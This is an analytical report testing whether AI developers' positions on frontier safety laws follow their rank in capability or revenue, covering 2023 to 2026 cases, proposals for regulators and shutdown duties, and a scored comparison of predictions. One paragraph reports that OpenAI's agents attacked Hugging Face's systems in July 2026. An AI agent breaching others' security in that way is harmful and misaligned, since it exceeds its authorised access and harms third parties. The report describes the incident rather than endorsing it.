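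Anthropic has defended itself more generally, by pointing to the exemptions for small developers in the laws it has supported. Amodei made this argument in a post on 16 August, before Sacks raised the threshold. According to 第一财经, he said that SB 53 entirely exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. This slightly overstates the exemption, because smaller developers of frontier models must still report serious incidents, though the heaviest duties begin at $500 million.

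A narrower version of the charge still holds, because the rules would burden smaller companies more than Anthropic. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $67 billion a year, so the $10 million audit from the earlier example would cost it 0.015% of its revenue. A company with revenue just above the $500 million threshold would pay 2%, more than a hundred times the share. Sacks's "most of Silicon Valley" may include medium-sized companies like this one. It is less clear that Anthropic would gain from their trouble, since a cost of 2% of revenue seldom closes a company and Anthropic's most dangerous competitors are larger.

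EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) mentions another of Sacks's arguments, that small specialised models put price pressure on the big developers. If so, a rule that made those models more expensive would help Anthropic, even though their makers are far from the frontier. Salop and Scheffman described this case, and the argument would be serious if the rule applied to them.

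Anthropic's calls for federal law, like OpenAI's, count for less because Congress had passed no such law eleven weeks after the first essay. But Anthropic also endorsed SB 53 and SB 315, which are now law and bind it.

### Meta's record

Meta's stance has barely changed. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. In August and September 2025, Meta set up two super PACs, one for California and one for other states, to support candidates friendly to the AI industry.

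Meta's rank fell sharply over the same period. It was the leading developer of open-weight models when it released Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, but Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba had overtaken it by September 2025. Zuckerberg warned in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, and in 2026 the company kept its best models closed. It still releases some open models, which according to Townhall trailed the best closed ones by about four months in September 2026.

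Meta's only favorable comment was on SB 53, which a spokesman called a step in the right direction. This does not amount to a change in position, because SB 53 was much lighter than SB 1047, and a company can dislike heavy rules while tolerating light ones.

A second possible softening came during the 2026 midterm elections, when Meta withdrew $25 million of the $65 million it had put into its AI campaign, according to a report by the journalist Teddy Schleifer that Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the politics had turned against opponents of regulation. Meta may equally have thought the money would do no good, and the remaining $40 million is still a large sum.

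If a company falls from leader to laggard without changing its stance, each version of the theory must be wrong about it at least once. In 2024, when Meta was level with OpenAI, the rivals'-costs version predicted that it would support SB 1047, but Meta opposed it. By 2025 Meta had fallen behind, and the same version correctly predicted opposition. The catch-up version was right in 2024 and wrong in 2025. Neither version predicts Meta's stance in both years unless something other than its models determines its rank.

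### Current rank and expected rank

A constant stance counts against rank as a cause only if rank changed on the measure the company cares about. Meta kept its stance when its models fell behind, which is good evidence against capability as the cause. But Meta was already very rich in 2024, and according to Townhall it made more than $60 billion in profit in 2025. If its managers judge a rule by whether the company can afford to comply, nothing relevant changed, so Meta's record is no evidence against wealth as the cause.

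Anthropic, by contrast, was close to the top in capability at every date in the table, so its steady support for safety laws is unsurprising if rank is measured by capability. Its revenue changed enormously, so revenue is the only measure on which its record tests whether a firm's stance changes with its rank. As its revenue changed, Anthropic continued to support safety laws, and its demands grew.

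Expected rank may matter more than either, since a law outlasts most leads. Suppose a company puts the chance that it will be a leader when the law applies at p. It gains g from the law if it is a leader and loses l if it is a laggard. It should support the law if

p × g > (1 − p) × l

which is the same as p > l ÷ (g + l). With an invented gain of $30 million and loss of $10 million, the dividing line is 0.25. A company whose chances rose from 0.3 to 0.9 would support the law throughout, and so would one whose chances fell from 0.9 to 0.3. Its rank could change a great deal without the company ever having a reason to change sides.

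This explains Anthropic's stance fairly well. Even in 2024, when it had little revenue, it had one of the best models in the world and could reasonably give itself better than one chance in four. By 2026 it had committed to about $800 billion of computing power, by Mowshowitz's count, which makes little sense for a company that expects to fall behind. That autumn it said that "you can't do safety from second place", a comment that is also on Calvin's list.

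The rank Meta expected to hold does not explain its stance. Meta could outspend almost every competitor, and in 2025 it was offering researchers extraordinary pay to catch up, so it presumably thought it had a decent chance of leading again. If it had the same gains and losses at stake as Anthropic, it should have supported the same laws. Explaining why it didn't requires assuming that a safety law is worth less to Meta than to Anthropic even when both are leading. Meta's business interest in open-weight models might be the reason, but that is a difference in what the companies sell rather than in their place in the race.

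Recruiting gives Anthropic its own reason to keep its stance. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* argues that the company's support for regulation is sincere and also helps it recruit and keep the best researchers, while the super PAC funded by one of OpenAI's founders has put off some of OpenAI's staff. Amodei describes a similar effect in Part 2. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. A reputation that attracts scarce researchers is valuable at any rank, and Anthropic would damage it by changing sides whenever its rank changed.

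## Firms that changed their stance without a matching change in rank

Unlike Anthropic and Meta, which kept their stances while their ranks moved, OpenAI changed its stance while its models stayed at or near the top, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until the autumn of 2026. In that period it asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, fought several safety laws, and then asked Congress for mandatory rules. Google also changed its stance, from opposing SB 1047 to proposing a regulator for frontier models, and in the same year its models caught up with the leaders. If that rise explains the change of stance, it should have come first.

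| Date | What the company did | Its rank in capability |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman asks the Senate for a licensing agency | First on the Epoch index |
| August 2024 | OpenAI opposes SB 1047 | Second, a point behind Anthropic |
| August 2024 | Google opposes SB 1047 | Fourth, three points behind Anthropic |
| August 2025 | OpenAI asks California to accept voluntary agreements in place of its own rules | First on the Epoch index |
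| June 2026 | OpenAI proposes mandatory federal testing | Level with Anthropic at the top |
| June and July 2026 | Google, then Hassabis, propose an industry-funded regulator | Third, six points behind OpenAI |
| 9 September 2026 | OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory rules | First on the Epoch index |
| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence | Third on the Artificial Analysis index |
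| 30 November 2026 | Hassabis backs a global pact | Second on the Artificial Analysis index |

### What OpenAI asked for

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license any AI project above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the licence. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* called this the centrepiece of his testimony. His prepared text was more cautious, asking the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements", along with internal and external testing before release (SiliconANGLE (2023)). With registration the government only learns that a model exists, while a licensing agency can refuse a licence. Altman also preferred to base the threshold on a model's capabilities rather than on computing power, according to The Washington Times (2023).

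Eight months before the hearing, OpenAI asked EU officials for lighter duties under the AI Act. It then opposed SB 1047 and tried to replace most of California's later rules with voluntary agreements. OpenAI resisted particular laws while praising regulation in general, so it did not turn against regulation after the testimony.

The real change came in 2026. In February Altman said at a summit in India that AI urgently needed rules, and that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). On 2 June OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for a federal law that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department, to evaluate the most capable models. Six days later Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built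 for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary.

OpenAI's view of state laws also shifted, and two posts by Chris Lehane, eight weeks apart, show when. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published on 15 July, Lehane (2026) praised what he called "reverse federalism", in which states copy one another's laws until they in effect create a national standard. He wanted those laws to require published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. But he did not want states to manage national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, a position close to Jason Kwon's argument against SB 1047 two years earlier.

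In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026) asked for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and endorsed four California bills. One of them, SB 813, sets up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks. Lehane still preferred federal assessments, but he now thought California could start without them. He admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

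The endorsements are weaker evidence than they look, partly because all four bills had already passed the legislature. AB 1405 regulates AI auditors, AB 1864 requires gene-synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards, and SB 813 mainly concerns the assessors. Only SB 1119 puts duties directly on a company like OpenAI, and it covers children's use of companion chatbots, not catastrophes.

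Lehane also listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported", which overstates its support given the company's letter of August 2025. OpenAI's support for Illinois's SB 315 is stronger evidence of a change, because that law requires developers to get independent verification of their main safety disclosures. A yearly outside audit was one of the main duties in SB 1047, so OpenAI has changed sides on audits.

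OpenAI has moved the other way on the power to stop a model. In 2023 Altman wanted an agency that could refuse or withdraw a licence. In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI wrote that CAISI's job is "not to approve or block deployments" (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). OpenAI therefore backed more actual laws in 2026 than in 2023 but asked for a weaker regulator, while its rank hardly changed.

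### Google moved before it caught up

Google responded coolly to Altman's licensing idea in 2023. OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* reports that Kent Walker, who runs Google's global affairs, thought licensing was worth exploring but wanted a broader approach involving many agencies. According to Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'*, Google wanted existing regulators of banking, medicine and other fields to handle AI in their own areas.

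In June 2026 Google proposed a specialised body after all. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls it a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. The industry would fund it and a federal agency would oversee it. Auditors would check once a year whether each company had followed its own published safety framework, and would report confidentially after the company had a chance to correct any problems. Before releasing a substantially new model, a company would attest that it had followed its framework. Tougher audits against technical standards could come later. Google suggested an initial threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the number that Sacks attacked in Anthropic's draft. A measure of dangerous capability would replace this threshold once somebody devises one.

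It is unclear how binding this would be. Google compares FARO to private bodies that write and enforce binding rules for their members, but Walker (2026) described the audits as "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

The white paper appeared on 25 June, 19 days before Hassabis's better-known essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Hassabis based his proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would at first share models with the new body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once its tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis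 calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said he hoped to have it working before the end of the year. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan of this type, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy.

Both proposals came while Google was well behind, and its brief lead on the Artificial Analysis index began only in late October. Google's stance therefore changed before its rank rose, but the rivals'-costs version requires the opposite order.

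The catch-up version, in which a company that has fallen behind wants the leaders slowed, fits Google better. But a fixed 30-day review would delay Google's own frontier models as much as OpenAI's, so the gap between them would stay the same. Only the coordinated slowdown could help Google catch up, and Hassabis mentions it as a possible later step. He was still calling for rules in November, when Google was back near the top.

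### Who could stop a model

By mid-July the three best-known heads of AI companies had each published a plan. They agreed less than several journalists suggested when they wrote that the three had converged. Constantin (2026), for example, reported in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three wanted independent testing before release and a body that could restrict access to dangerous models.

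| Proposal | Who would test the model | Who could block its release |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's federal agency | Outside evaluators | The agency, from the first day |
| OpenAI's federal blueprint | CAISI | Nobody; CAISI would recommend fixes |
| Altman's international forum | Independent technical experts | Not settled; access to models and markets would depend on following the rules |
| Google's FARO | The company, with yearly outside audits of its procedures | Not settled; the company would attest to its own compliance |
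| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later the body, for the US market |

Altman had raised the forum at a G7 summit on 17 June (Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026)) and set it out in the Financial Times two weeks later. He wrote that it could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs", but left enforcement open (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026)). Unlike an aircraft, what a company trains inside a data centre is mostly hidden from inspectors.

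*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) adds Meta and Microsoft to the comparison. Zuckerberg would give the government access to models still in training, and staff to help examine them. But he rejects a review before release, arguing that even a month's delay could lose the United States its lead. Microsoft still relies on a 2023 plan to license powerful models and the data centres that train them. The paper misnames FARO as the "Federal AI Regulation Organization" and wrongly reports that OpenAI has not addressed whether CAISI should be able to halt a release, although the blueprint rules this out.

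On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend further safeguards for the most powerful systems, and Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed again in the proposals they sent him. On 15 October Anthropic proposed letting California's attorney general ask a court to suspend a model's deployment, internal use or further development if independent assessors confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. A state-run fund would pay the assessors so that they would not depend on the companies they checked. OpenAI replied on 20 October by proposing that developers be required to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises, according to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*. OpenAI pointed out that no single switch works for every system. Stopping one might mean halting its training, isolating an agent or cutting off its network access, and a developer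 often can't shut down copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

Under Anthropic's plan a judge could overrule a company that refused to stop, while OpenAI's would normally leave the decision to the company, which would break the law if it failed to act. The proposal still marks a change for OpenAI. The bill it had opposed in 2024 included a duty to be able to shut down a model, and it was now suggesting a similar duty to the same state.

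### The statements of 30 November

On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second pacing essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system that was far beyond their understanding. They also wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the developer would mainly need to show that it can still monitor what its model is doing.

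They would set the thresholds largely by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p_i is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next at position i, then over N pieces

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i]

A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower number. The result depends on the text and on how the model divides it into pieces, which is a problem for a shared standard. Pachocki, whose essay of 22 November prepared the proposal, concedes that values are hard to compare between companies and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays this from TechCrunch, adds that OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders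 cannot verify them.

Altman and Brockman name no law, agency or enforcer. They write that society must decide how far superintelligence should go, and that OpenAI would rather never build it than give up human control. On X, Altman called the limits "not a natural position for me to be excited about" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). OpenAI had slipped to third on the Artificial Analysis index by then, so under the catch-up version it would want the leaders firmly restrained. OpenAI had asked more clearly for binding law in September, when it was first on the Epoch index.

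Hassabis was vaguer. He endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right", according to Ya Libnan. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that week that "there is no path forward without regulation".

### What else changed, and when

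Between 2 June and 14 July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published plans for federal oversight of frontier models. The three firms ranked differently in the race, so they were probably responding to something that affected all of them. The dates rule out some possible causes.

The change of administration in January 2025 fits the firms' hard line against safety rules that year, but not their shift in 2026. In its submission to the new administration, Google complained that AI policy had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and welcomed signs that this was changing. The same president was in office when Google proposed FARO, although his administration had become less relaxed by then, after the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills. It issued an executive order on frontier models in the same week as OpenAI's blueprint. The White House chose the National Security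 Agency to judge the risks, while OpenAI preferred the civilian CAISI (SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026)). Altman's appeal in India came months before the order.

Then officials began to interfere with particular releases. In June the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic briefly withdrew both. OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 first to partners approved by the government. Axios calls this improvised regulation, and it changes the calculation in the inequality, which compares a rule with no rule. If improvised interventions cost a company D, and a settled procedure would end them, the company gains from the procedure if

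G − C + D > 0

Suppose a rule costs a company $50 million, doesn't affect its rivals, and saves it $80 million in unpredictable delays. The company should support the rule whatever its rank. Lehane made almost this argument in July, when he complained of "an undefined federal process" and asked for a consistent, repeatable one. Rank may still matter a little, because the government intervened against the two companies at the top of the Epoch index. But Google made a similar request even though the government hadn't intervened against it. And OpenAI's blueprint came a week before Anthropic published its safety documentation for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the intervention cannot have prompted the blueprint.

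The agent incidents came too late to explain most of the proposals. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on the 16th, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until the 20th. By then OpenAI had published its blueprint, Google its white paper, Altman his article and Hassabis his essay. The incidents may explain what OpenAI did next. It changed its mind about SB 813 between Lehane's two posts, the same period in which the attack was disclosed, while staying at or near the top of the Epoch index. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) makes the same connection. Lehane does not name Hugging Face in his September post, but he asks for a duty to warn any organisation whose security a model has breached.

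Most evidence of pressure from employees is later still. Just before Thanksgiving 2026, Axios reported that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones (Ya Libnan). This may have influenced the statements of 30 November. But there was some dissent as early as 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee turned whistleblower, supported SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed. That year, a researcher at a leading company also told Lovely that safety colleagues seemed broadly in favour of the bill.

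Competition from cheaper open-weight models would give the American companies a commercial reason to want rules. The Chinese company Moonshot surprised the industry with its model Kimi K3 in July, but *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) covered it as fresh news on July 21, a week after Hassabis's essay, so the release may not have prompted the essay. Chinese open-weight models had been gaining for at least a year before that, so competition from them could still have been a motive. Hassabis's plan partly fits this motive because it would cover frontier models from any country, open or closed. But it would exempt models below the frontier, which are the usual cheap alternative. Lehane wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and both OpenAI and Google signed statements supporting open models that summer.

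By September both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Star. Such a company might want predictable rules, or want to look responsible to investors. It is hard to tell when this motive would have begun, because companies start preparing long before they announce a sale. But Google's parent company has been publicly traded since 2004, so a share sale cannot explain why Google changed its stance in the same weeks.

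Lehane attributed the change in stance to the jump in capabilities, and the Epoch figures support that explanation better than one based on rank. Between August 2024 and July 2026, the score of OpenAI's best model rose by 32 points and Google's by 28. At the dates in the earlier table, OpenAI was never more than three points from its nearest competitor, so its place among its competitors stayed about the same while the models became far more powerful. Revenue, public anxiety and government attention also grew over those two years, so the figures cannot establish that capability was the cause. Meta faced the same developments and still rejects a review before release, so whatever changed the other firms' stances did not affect every company equally.

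### Support in principle and support for a bill

A company can consistently favour regulation while opposing a series of bills if the bills share a fault. OpenAI said the fault was that states had written them. Its lobbying in Brussels had already cast doubt on that explanation, and it dropped the objection in 2026, when it backed state laws until Congress acts. It is simpler to apply the earlier coding rule, which does not count a general call for regulation as a stance. Under that rule, OpenAI changed its stance once, in 2026, after resisting the main safety rules in Europe and California for about three years.

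An endorsement reveals more when it costs the company more. If a rule would cost a company C, and endorsing it raises its chance of passing by Δq, the expected cost of the endorsement is about Δq × C. For example, if a rule would cost a company $50 million and its endorsement raises the chance of passage from 40% to 60%, the endorsement costs $10 million. Calling for some future federal law costs nearly nothing. Endorsing the four California bills also cost OpenAI little, since the legislature had finished with them and most of the duties fell on others.

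Other conduct is harder to dismiss. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that OpenAI was lobbying Congress for a national safety framework in private as well as in public, and a company that only wanted the credit would not need to lobby privately. Lehane promised to support legislation even if OpenAI would have designed it differently, which is a higher standard than the company met in 2024. By OpenAI's account, pausing training and evaluation that September hurt its competitive position, though the pause is better evidence that the company takes the danger seriously than that it wants a law. However, Brockman, who signed the November statement, was a main backer of the super PAC that attacked Alex Bores over the RAISE Act, a law that OpenAI now says it supported.

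Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) suggested in July that governments accept the companies' offer on the condition that the standards be enforceable. This would also test the companies' sincerity, since a company that means to follow the standards loses little by being bound to them.

There is less evidence about Google. In its June paper, it says it has supported state laws on frontier models but does not name one, and neither the paper nor Hassabis's essay commits it to a bill. Google also repeats in the paper that AI is "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well". Walker had used the same words in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*, when legislators from Connecticut to California were proposing their own laws. Google opposed the best-known of those proposals.

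## How often rank predicts stance

The theory could still be right most of the time despite several exceptions, so the cases that fit it matter too. The best examples come from Europe, where two lagging firms fought the AI Act for the reasons the rivals'-costs version of the theory predicts.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha against the AI Act

Mistral was founded in April 2023 and had 22 employees. Within about two months its representatives were meeting the head of the European Commission's digital department, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. It argued in its lobby papers that the law should regulate the uses of AI models, not the models themselves.

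Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, made the same argument in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduces: "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." He compared language models to the programming language C, which nobody regulates even though people write malware in it.

Both companies feared that strict rules would put them at a massive disadvantage to American and Chinese competitors, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy took their side and rejected binding obligations for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on. Meyer (2023) explains in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the three countries' plan would have covered the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

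The tiered proposal they blocked set stricter duties for "high-impact" models, including attack testing before release and outside audits afterwards, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). Under the catch-up version, Mistral and Aleph Alpha should have welcomed a rule that would burden the companies ahead of them most. They may have opposed it because they hoped to build high-impact models themselves, but their opposition still fits the rivals'-costs version better.

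The final law kept two tiers and set the threshold between them at 10²⁵ training operations. A later article in Verfassungsblog (2023) estimated that only GPT-4, and perhaps Gemini and one or two other models, were above it. Mensch then called the law "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said it was fine. In March 2025 Mensch still thought the law premature, but "in a workable state" (Bertuzzi (2025)). Both companies were as far behind as before, so their attitude changed because of the new rule.

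Mistral may not have been lobbying only on its own behalf. Corporate Europe Observatory relays a report that Google and Microsoft lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. The timing is suggestive but doesn't show that the two companies had coordinated.

Mensch has not softened his position since. In February 2026 he dismissed warnings of catastrophe as mostly a diversion and said the real danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote (Ta Nea's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε* (2026)). He answered Amodei's call to slow down with "Don't pace", according to TecnoAndroid's *Mistral, Mensch respinge l’appello a rallentare di Amodei*. In October he said large companies may have an incentive to stress the risks because this favours conditions that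 limit competition (ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026)).

Mensch therefore believes something close to the rivals'-costs version himself. His reply to Amodei also fits poorly with the catch-up version, since a company that is behind should welcome a slowdown by the leaders. He may expect any slowdown to apply to Mistral too, just after it has raised €3 billion to buy computing power. None of these remarks concerns a particular rule, though, so they don't count as a stance under the coding rules.

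### Cohere's objection to the authors

The Canadian company Cohere sells AI models to businesses and governments. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, published Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's first pacing essay. He accused the largest American companies of using fear to get an exemption from competition law and called the result a cartel. He also wrote that "AI needs guardrails" and that the dispute was over who writes them.

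Gomez's main historical example is the credit rating industry. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved three firms to rate bonds and never published criteria for others to qualify. The companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings. There were still only three approved firms 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to bad mortgage securities.

This warning applies well to outside evaluators but less well to AI developers, because the barrier protected rating firms from their rivals but did not do the same for bond issuers. Anthropic's October proposal for California would also remove the conflict of interest that Gomez describes, because a state-run fund would pay the assessors.

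Cohere may not be a laggard in the sense used here, because it has chosen to build smaller custom models rather than compete at the frontier. Still, its objection sounds like a laggard's complaint, and it is far behind on revenue. It reportedly had $240 million in annual recurring revenue early in 2026, according to BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric*. At that size, it would have avoided SB 53's heaviest duties, which begin at $500 million in revenue.

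Gomez does not oppose regulation either. He told Axios (2023) that he welcomed governments' early interest in it, though he wanted different rules for business software and consumer products. Two days after his essay, he said that the risks are real and that the solutions will come from the public and government, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). But he rejects a pause, which he called a stupid and unrealistic posture in an interview reported in Boursorama's *IA : le patron de Cohere alerte sur la dépendance technologique de l’Europe*. His position fits the rivals'-costs version only where the leading firms would write the rules.

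### Microsoft and licensing

Microsoft looks like an exception in the other direction, because it asked for a strict rule while trailing in capability. *Microsoft joins calls for a new A.I. regulator* (Kahn, 2023) reported that the company's president, Brad Smith, called in May 2023 for a new US agency to license powerful models and the data centres that train and run them. Microsoft's AI products then depended on OpenAI's GPT-4, and it had no comparable model of its own.

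By revenue, however, Microsoft was one of the largest companies in the world, and its plan looks like a textbook case of raising rivals' costs. The plan would have required developers to know who their customers were. As Kahn points out, people who release open models can hardly know this, because anyone can download the model. A year later, SB 1047 contained a similar duty for companies that rent out computing power, and Microsoft stayed officially neutral.

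Microsoft's position in 2026 depends even more on what it sells. In September Smith backed independent evaluators but said safety would not advance if the world left it to one or two entities, meaning OpenAI and Anthropic. He said companies like Microsoft, which make the software that controls and monitors AI agents, were also critical (Bloomberg's *Microsoft President Backs Deployment of AI Safety Evaluators* (2026)). In October he asked for an "emergency brake" and a legal duty to report incidents and inform victims (Geo News' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026)). Rules like these would create customers for monitoring software even if Microsoft's own models never caught up.

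### The count

The table below is this report's own coding of the companies' stances. "For" means in favor of binding rules, so a company that wanted Congress to override state laws is marked "against" in the preemption column. A blank cell means the company took no clear position or none is known. Aleph Alpha has no row because it agreed in 2026 to merge with Cohere, as Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026) reports.

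| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | Preemption (2025) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal proposals (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Against | Against | Against | For |
| Google | Against | Against | | For |
| Meta | Against | Against | | Against |
| Anthropic | | For | For | For |
| xAI | For | | | For |
| Microsoft | | | | For |
| Cohere | | | | |
| Mistral | | | | |

The preemption column follows a July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, which listed Meta as a supporter of preemption and found nothing on xAI.

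Some of the other cells are debatable. Anthropic's cell for SB 1047 is blank because the company gave the bill conditional support and then declined to endorse the final text. Meta's for SB 53 is blank because it praised the bill only after the legislature had passed it. The last column is looser than the others because the companies were responding to different plans, not one bill. Google counts as "for" although its audits would be voluntary at first. xAI counts as "for" because Musk praised Hassabis's plan, and that praise was more specific than Musk's later complaints about regulation. Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) also lists Musk among the executives who wanted AI development to slow down, but wanting a voluntary slowdown doesn't show support for a rule.

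A company counts as a leader by capability if its best model was within five points of the top score on the Epoch index. The margin of error is several points, so a stricter cutoff would mean little. Both 2025 columns use the scores for September 2025. By revenue, Google, Meta and Microsoft count as leaders throughout because their other businesses could pay for compliance. OpenAI is also a leader throughout, Anthropic becomes one in 2026, and xAI never does.

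The two versions of the theory compete with a rule that ignores rank and predicts that a company will repeat its previous stance. That rule needs an earlier entry in the same row, so the comparison covers only the ten cells that have one: three on preemption, two on SB 53 and five on the federal proposals. For the federal proposals, with rank measured by capability, the predictions are:

| Company | Points behind the top | Rivals'-costs | Catch-up | Previous stance | Actual stance |
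|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | For | Against | Against | For |
| Anthropic | 0.3 | For | Against | For | For |
| Google | 6.2 | Against | For | Against | For |
| Meta | 6.7 | Against | For | Against | Against |
| xAI | 7.0 | Against | For | For | For |

The rivals'-costs version is right about OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so it scores 3 ÷ 5 = 60%. The catch-up version is right about the other two and scores 40%. Repeating the previous stance works for Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which is again 60%. Over all ten cells the results are:

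| Predictor | Rank by revenue | Rank by capability |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals'-costs version | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Catch-up version | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Previous stance | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The two versions of the theory make opposite predictions, so their correct predictions always add up to ten. When firms are ranked by capability, neither version does better than chance. When they are ranked by revenue, the popular version does worse than chance, and its three correct predictions are all about 2026. The rule that ignores rank is wrong only about OpenAI and Google, the two companies that changed sides that year.

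The catch-up version gets a surprisingly good 7 of 10 right, but most of them for the wrong reason. In this version, leaders oppose rules that would delay them, but SB 53 delays no release. Delay is also not the obvious reason for wanting preemption, which would spare companies every kind of duty in state laws. The version is more convincing about Meta in 2026, because Zuckerberg's stated objection to a review before release was delay (Pielemeier and colleagues).

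The previous-stance rule also has weaknesses. It doesn't explain why a company took its first position, and overlapping questions help its score, since a company that wants Congress to override state laws in March will probably object to a state bill in August. A rule that ignores differences between companies, and predicts that all of them opposed binding rules until 2025 and supported them in 2026, also gets 8 of 10 right. Nobody would have proposed that rule without seeing the table first, but its score suggests that the year mattered at least as much as rank.

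The European code of practice is treated separately because signing it was voluntary. If rank means capability, the decisions of the five companies just compared fit the rivals'-costs version very well. The three leaders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the code and Meta refused. xAI signed only part of it, which fits neither prediction cleanly, so it is left out of the score. But Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cohere also signed, although all five trailed in capability. Including them lowers the version's score from 4 of 4 to 4 of 9.

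### What a different coding would do

Ten cells is a very small sample. Guessing by coin flip would get at least eight right about 5% of the time and at least seven right about 17% of the time. When revenue is the measure, the previous-stance rule beats the catch-up version by only one cell, so coding one cell differently can remove the difference.

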